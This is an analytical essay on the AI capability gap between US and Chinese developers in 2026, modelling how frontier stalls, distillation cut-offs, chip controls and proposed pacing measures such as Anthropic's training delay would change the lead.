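Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October, is a much stronger candidate. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, placing fourth (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That was 11 points more than K3 (Cheng, 2026, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*) and put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). K3.1 Pro would score below 161 only if Artificial Analysis's ranking overstated its capability relative to GPT-6 Astra by more than 5 ECI points.

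Raschka's figures support the same conclusion. On the index he uses, the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro was Fable 5.1, at the start of September, so K3.1 Pro must have outscored the original Fable 5. A Chinese developer has therefore probably matched Mythos Preview's general ability, about 6.6 months after that model's restricted release and two months sooner than scaling01's central projection. This is uncertain because both indexes come from Artificial Analysis, whose main index put Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier than the ECI did.

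Mythos Preview stood out for its hacking ability. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By late June, security researchers had found that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding but trailed it in other areas, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. CAISI's tests showed the same model far behind at exploiting bugs, so that skill was apparently harder to match than finding them.

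Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better at exploitation. In an Epoch AI test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. This is a serious capability, but a patch shows where the flaw is, and finding a flaw without that help is harder.

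Moonshot has also begun to withhold some cybersecurity capability, so the best Chinese release no longer shows what the best Chinese developer can do in this field. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training, including the reinforcement-learning environments. Cheng reports that on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released model scored 81.0% and a comparable version without the safeguards scored 90.5%.

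### Kimi K3 and the models the leaders held back

Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026 because it seemed to have caught up with leading American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited tests by the evaluator Arena in which K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. The article also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

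scaling01 reads the episode as a release stall. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the law on releasing models with dangerous cyber, chemical or biological skills had become so uncertain. In his view, nobody would have talked about Chinese developers catching up if GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, which he presumed had finished training, had been on sale. The scores published since then make it possible to check some of this.

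The public frontier rose by only 0.8 points between 23 April and mid-August, when its usual pace would have added more than 4. Over the shorter period up to Kimi K3's announcement, the US lead fell from 10.7 points to 5.2. If the leaders had kept improving at 14 points a year from April, the lead would have been 7.6 points on the day K3 appeared. The slowdown therefore accounts for a little less than half of the narrowing, and Moonshot's progress accounts for the rest.

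Even that may overstate the slowdown. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trendline in April, and Fable 5 was 0.9 points below it in mid-July. Differences of this size are normal when developers release models at irregular intervals, so in July the public scores alone gave little reason to suspect that anyone was holding models back.

Later releases give scaling01 some support. Claude Opus 5, which came out eight days after K3, scored slightly lower than Fable 5 and did not move the frontier. Fable 5.1 then reached 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Epoch AI had refitted the index by then, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point. Adjusting for that, GPT-6 Astra was about 8 points ahead of K3. If it had been on sale in July, the gap would have looked much as it did in the spring, but only OpenAI knows whether it was finished by then.

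In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, about 6 points above the frontier's trendline from September. The end of a release stall should produce a sudden jump after several flat months, but a breakthrough would produce the same jump.

One objection to this explanation of K3's success is that leaders have always held models back. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume, the delay before Fable 5 went on sale was 114 days. A delay makes followers look closer than they are, but it can only shrink the apparent gap if it gets longer. It may have done so for GPT-6, but for Fable 5 it was about half as long as for GPT-4.

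K3's results also depended partly on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that it outscored Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to how easily a developer can train for public benchmarks.

While it lasts, a release stall looks the same from outside as a real one, because the top score stays flat and followers approach it. After a real stall, followers would stay level with the leaders until someone found a way to improve again, but after a release stall the gap reopens as soon as the leaders publish what they have. K3.1 Pro's results fit a release stall more closely. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place in October, and by early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes'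 *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### Why the effect of teacher access stays hidden

In all these episodes, the leaders pulled ahead when they introduced a new kind of model or scaled one up. No ban or restriction had an effect of similar size. But this is only weak evidence that followers can manage without frontier models to learn from, because none of the restrictions really deprived them of one. Resellers got around the bans, OpenAI sold o1's answers while hiding its reasoning, and GPT-5.5 Pro was on sale 16 days after Mythos Preview appeared.

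The followers' other resources were also changing. Moonshot's models grew from about one trillion parameters in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3. Chinese developers have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, according to Axios, in amounts that outsiders cannot track from month to month. From 2025 on, any follower could read DeepSeek's detailed account of how to train a reasoning model.

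K3.1 Pro comes closest to changing only one thing. It uses the same base model as K3, and Moonshot credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The 11-point gain in three months is strong evidence of what that training can do, but other developers' models may have contributed. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all became available as possible teachers or graders in those three months, and in September Anthropic accused Moonshot of training on Claude's replies. Moonshot hasn't released a version that would show how much of the gain came from its own tasks.

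Comparing Chinese followers with American ones doesn't settle it either. Meta and xAI face no regional ban, and they too were behind Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on the ECI, nearly 7 points less than R1 had scored in January. Easy access to frontier models is therefore not enough to keep a follower close, but the comparison doesn't show whether a follower with Moonshot's skills and fewer chips could stay close without that access.

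A better test would compare two similar followers, only one of which had lost access to the frontier models it learned from. Anthropic's October defences might eventually allow such a comparison, if they hold and if some developers relied on Claude much more than others did. It would have to use models whose training began after October 2026, and followers will not release most of those until 2027. Anthropic also decided in November to delay its next training run, but that delay is just as recent and too short to count as a stall.

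## Models and forecasts of a stall and of a cut

Past episodes don't show how much followers depend on the outputs of frontier models, so any forecast has to assume it. A small calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much that assumption matters. The leader starts 8 ECI points ahead, which matches the gap Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The leader gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 14. A share d of the follower's gains depends on new outputs from frontier models and ends when access ends.

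### A worked example

Write G for the gap, L for the leader's speed and F for the follower's speed. Then, with time in years:

- Time to catch up in a stall = G / F
- Gap after t years of an access cut = G + (L − (1 − d)F) × t
- Time to catch up in a stall with a cut = G / ((1 − d)F)

If nothing changes, the gap grows from 8 points to 10 in a year. In a stall, a follower that keeps its speed closes the 8-point gap in 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months. In a cut with d at 30%, the follower gains 9.8 points a year, and the gap reaches about 14 points after a year. If the stall and the cut happen at once, the follower catches up in about 10 months.

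The cut would probably affect followers more gradually because they could draw on stored outputs. If the loss built up evenly over the first year, the gap at the end of that year would be about 12 points instead of 14.

The stall figure probably errs the other way, because the teacher's help should fade as the student approaches its level. Suppose the dependent part of the follower's speed shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap:

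follower's speed = (1 − d)F + dF × (gap / 8)

The time to catch up is then (8 / dF) × ln(1 / (1 − d)). With d at 30%, that is 8.2 months. Adding a cut to the stall now delays the follower by less than two months, because the teacher was already losing its value.

| Share d | Gap after a year's cut (points) | Stall, teacher's help fades (months to close) | Stall and cut (months to close) |
|---|---|---|---|
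| 0% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 11.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 17.0 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| 70% | 19.8 | 11.8 | 22.9 |

Up to about 50%, the follower catches up within 14 months of a stall with or without access. Above that, access matters a great deal, and at 100% a follower without access would never catch up.

### Fewer points behind, more months behind

During a stall, the backward-looking lag can grow while the follower gains ground. In the example, the leader gained its last 8 points in six months, so the follower starts six months behind. Each month of the stall adds a month to the age of every frontier model. The follower offsets this only by reaching levels that the leader passed more recently, and it does so too slowly if it improves more slowly than the leader used to. With a stall, a cut and d at 30%, the two measures move in opposite directions:

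| Months into the stall | Gap (points) | Backward-looking lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

In the ninth month, followers' lag would have grown from six months to nine and a half, just before they drew level.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Pacing might halve the leaders' progress to 8 points a year. A follower that still gained 14 points a year would then catch up in 16 months. It would need 28 months if the teacher model's help faded as the gap closed, and more than four years if it lost access to the teacher altogether.

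A cut therefore gives leaders much more extra time if they slow down than if they stop. When the leaders move at half speed, they gain 8 points a year and the cut-off follower gains 9.8, so the gap closes very slowly. This result is sensitive to d. If d were 20%, the follower would catch up in two and a half years, and if d were above 43%, it would never catch up. A cut-off follower will eventually overtake leaders that slow down unless they still progress at least as fast as it does.

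In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would look like if American developers slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown and US-derived. The homegrown sources are domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement-learning environments, espionage, returning staff, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is comparatively fixable.

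Their US-derived share is larger than d, because an access cut would stop only some of these channels. A stall would affect a different set:

| Source | After an access cut | In a frontier stall |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No new outputs | Continues, but helps less as the gap closes |
| American models as research assistants | Ends | Continues, with assistants that no longer improve |
| Purchased environments | Continues unless a government bans it | Shrinks if leaders order fewer |
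| Smuggled or rented chips | Continues | Continues, unless chips caused the stall |
| Espionage and returning staff | Continues | Continues, with fewer new methods to learn |

A follower could get half its progress from American sources and still lose only a fifth of it when providers close its accounts.

### A tenth of the compute

Compute limits how fast a follower can improve on its own. Epoch AI judges each way of compensating for scarce compute by whether it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. For example, a method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute just as far behind.

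Epoch AI thinks inventing better methods fails that test. A shortage of chips pushes developers to economise, but they need chips to test ideas, and experiments take up most of the compute AI companies use. Some inventions also bring larger gains in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

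Copying does work, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them the cost of research.

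Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the follower. From several imperfect comparisons, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten times. Qwen models distilled from R1 matched the science scores of models with several times as much pretraining compute, and on easier mathematics the saving was a hundredfold or more. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers made other improvements too, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

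A saving of this kind suggests a different model of a cut, in which the follower loses ground only once. Suppose distillation lets a follower manage with a third of the compute it would otherwise need. Losing distillation would set it back by the time it takes to triple its effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods). If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that takes nine and a half months, and the follower then advances at its old speed. At 14 points a year, the total loss is about 11 points. In the worked example with d at 30%, the loss instead grows by 4.2 points every year and passes 11 points in the third year. Existing evidence can't show which model is closer to the truth, but the difference matters for policy because a one-off setback gives the leaders a fixed amount of extra time, while a permanent slowdown gives them more every year.

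In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought starts from research speed instead. He puts total American AI compute at nine times China's, but a leading American developer's compute at only about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives roughly 1.9 times the research speed, because adding experiments and AI researchers has diminishing returns.

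Applying that ratio to the worked example gives a rough estimate of how much followers import. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would gain 16/1.9, or 8.4 points a year, instead of 14. The other 40% of the 14 points would have to come from others, through published methods, copied ideas and distillation. Parrack's ratio assumes that both developers have equally capable AI helping them, so a leader with better models should have a larger advantage. Even so, 40% is closer to a ceiling on d than an estimate of it, because much of what followers import doesn't depend on access to anyone's model.

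### Whose compute counts

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one developer to match the American leaders, so comparing national compute totals may be misleading. CSIS judges that China has enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, like the one xAI built in Memphis, and possibly clusters several times larger. If current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of GPUs by 2030, which CSIS expects China to find much harder.

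RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) takes the opposing view that America's lead in compute allows more experiments and much wider use of AI, even if individual Chinese models match American ones. It puts the American share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%.

While the frontier advances, a follower country has to keep experimenting to keep up, so its total compute matters. If the frontier stalls, the country only has to reach a fixed level that others have already reached, and one well-supplied developer might be enough. A government that uses national compute totals to forecast the effects of a stall would therefore probably overestimate how long the leaders' advantage would last.

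### Would slower leaders slow everyone?

*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and fewer new American methods to use or steal. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

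That year is a judgement, but its implications can be calculated from the worked example. A six-month lead at 16 points a year is 8 points, so a follower that closes it in a year must have slowed from 14 points a year to 8. That requires a d of 43% if the American contribution stops at once, or about 70% if it fades as the gap closes. Both values are high for distillation alone, but the AI Futures Project also counts American algorithms, which would stop arriving in a halt. With an eight-month lead, d would need to be only 24% if the American contribution stopped at once.

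The simplest halt that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Followers would then have access to plenty of frontier outputs, so this would be a stall without a cut. One loophole is that companies might generate training data in advance and use it when the halt ends.

*America First*, a newsletter essay from around the same time, goes further and suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the public American models might slow the whole world without a treaty. It describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each non-American release comes from American models. The worked example supports a weaker claim. If d is 30% and the teacher's help grows and shrinks with the gap, leaders that slow from 16 to 12 points a year end up about 4 points ahead of a follower that also gains 12. But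 if the leaders slow below the 9.8 points a year that the follower gains on its own, it overtakes them.

None of these calculations would apply to a follower that stole a leader's parameters, because it would close the gap at once, however slow its own progress. Parrack regards the American lead as unreliable for this reason, and the AI Futures Project thinks leaders that slowed down while improving their security might end up further ahead than if they had raced.

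### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the American government enforces its chip controls more strictly and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The first scenario is possible in the worked example. A lead of 12 to 24 months is 16 to 32 points at the leader's speed. For the gap to reach that size in two years, the follower's speed would have to fall by 14% to 71%. A cut that reduced the follower's speed by 30% (d = 30%) would put the leader about 15 months ahead, with no change in chip supply.

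Anthropic's paper doesn't show how much of the lead would come from each measure, because its scenarios change chips and access together. It also describes no case in which the government acts but Chinese developers keep up, or in which the government does nothing and they fall behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, so the range is better read as part of its argument for them than as a neutral forecast.

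*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a more recent and less dramatic headline estimate, a lag of up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. At 16 points a year, a nine-month lag is 12 points. The gap in the example reaches that size about eight months after a cut.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.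 He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If every leader had stopped improving for six weeks, the follower in the example would have gained 1.6 points on them. The actual effect should be far smaller. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow it more than the delay does.

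At the leader's speed, a delay of two or three days amounts to about a tenth of a point on the ECI, too little to detect. OpenAI and Google also did not stop, so one company's delay was not a frontier stall. Parrack notes that forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI, too, by weeks to months that autumn. Delays like these could add up to a stall only if they hit all the leaders at the same time.

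In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a legal speed limit that could slow the leaders more. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

| Waiting period | Delay in Lifland's account | Delay to superintelligence in Gould and Bostock's |
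|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The second set of figures comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between the two sets isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock say the delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The total exceeds 60 days because the wait also slows the research that leads to later models.

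A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead Amodei estimates if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day version so short that it hardly reduces the danger. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause on AI research, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. The worked example supports him on that point, since a full stop gives the leaders less than two years even with d at 70% and access cut.

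### AI that speeds up the leaders' research

The calculation assumes constant speeds, but AI may already be making the leaders faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

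If the leader's speed doubled to 32 points a year and the follower's did not change, the gap would grow from 8 points to 26 in a year, even without a cut in access. If the leader then stalled, the follower would need 22 months to catch up, compared with seven months for the 8-point gap. If AI also made the follower 50% faster, the gap would still reach 19 points after a year.

Evidence from earlier in the year, before METR's estimate, was mixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted in August that Anthropic's recent models were on a faster trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup. In a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, did not regard the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic as strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration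 was imminent, though he was struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month. The worked example, however, requires only that the leader is getting faster, which can happen well before its research starts to sustain itself.

Automation would probably also raise d, because a follower that relies on a frontier model for more of its research loses more from a cut. Anthropic's second scenario includes this use among the ways Chinese developers approach parity. Followers' own models can already replace some of that help, but the leaders have more chips to run their assistants on. Epoch AI considers this the main uncertainty in its forecast, because it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

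A voluntary stall might end once the followers got close. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and Parrack argues that an American developer could match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute. The follower in the example might therefore come within a point or two of the leaders before the gap widened again.

### Chips and capital

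Whether a follower can keep gaining 14 points a year depends on its chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, leaving China reliant on some smuggling. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover selling chips but not renting time on them.

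Because of these routes, a worldwide chip shortage would hurt Chinese followers as well as the leaders. Most of the best chips they use, whether smuggled or rented, are made by TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes the leaders' chips. A disruption there that stalled the frontier would also stall much of the followers' progress. Domestic chips would spare China part of the damage, but their output is 4% of Nvidia's, too little to replace the lost supply. By contrast, a voluntary stall in the United States would help Chinese developers catch up if companies that had stopped training rented out their spare chips and some reached those developers.

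Stricter controls without a stall would work more gradually. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has changed little, which would explain why the capability gap has also changed little. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen as the leaders' new data centres open. If a chip shortage halved the follower's speed to 7 points a year, the gap in the example would reach 17 points after a year, the same as in a cut with d at 50%.

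Capital is less clearly a shared problem. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from Tencent. Some reports put the round at up to $15 billion, but no report said the deal had closed. In the same week, the AI chipmaker Biren sought about $510 million and Chinese state funds increased their support for another chip manufacturer, even as forecasters trimmed their revenue estimates for frontier developers.

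If American investors lost interest in AI, a developer with $12 billion could keep training for some time, and Tencent and the Chinese state might have reasons to keep investing that don't depend on American share prices. But DeepSeek sought this money during a boom, and its backers might also lose interest if the leaders' revenue collapsed. In the worked example, a follower that had raised its money beforehand would catch up with stalled leaders in seven months, while one whose speed halved for lack of money would need about 14.
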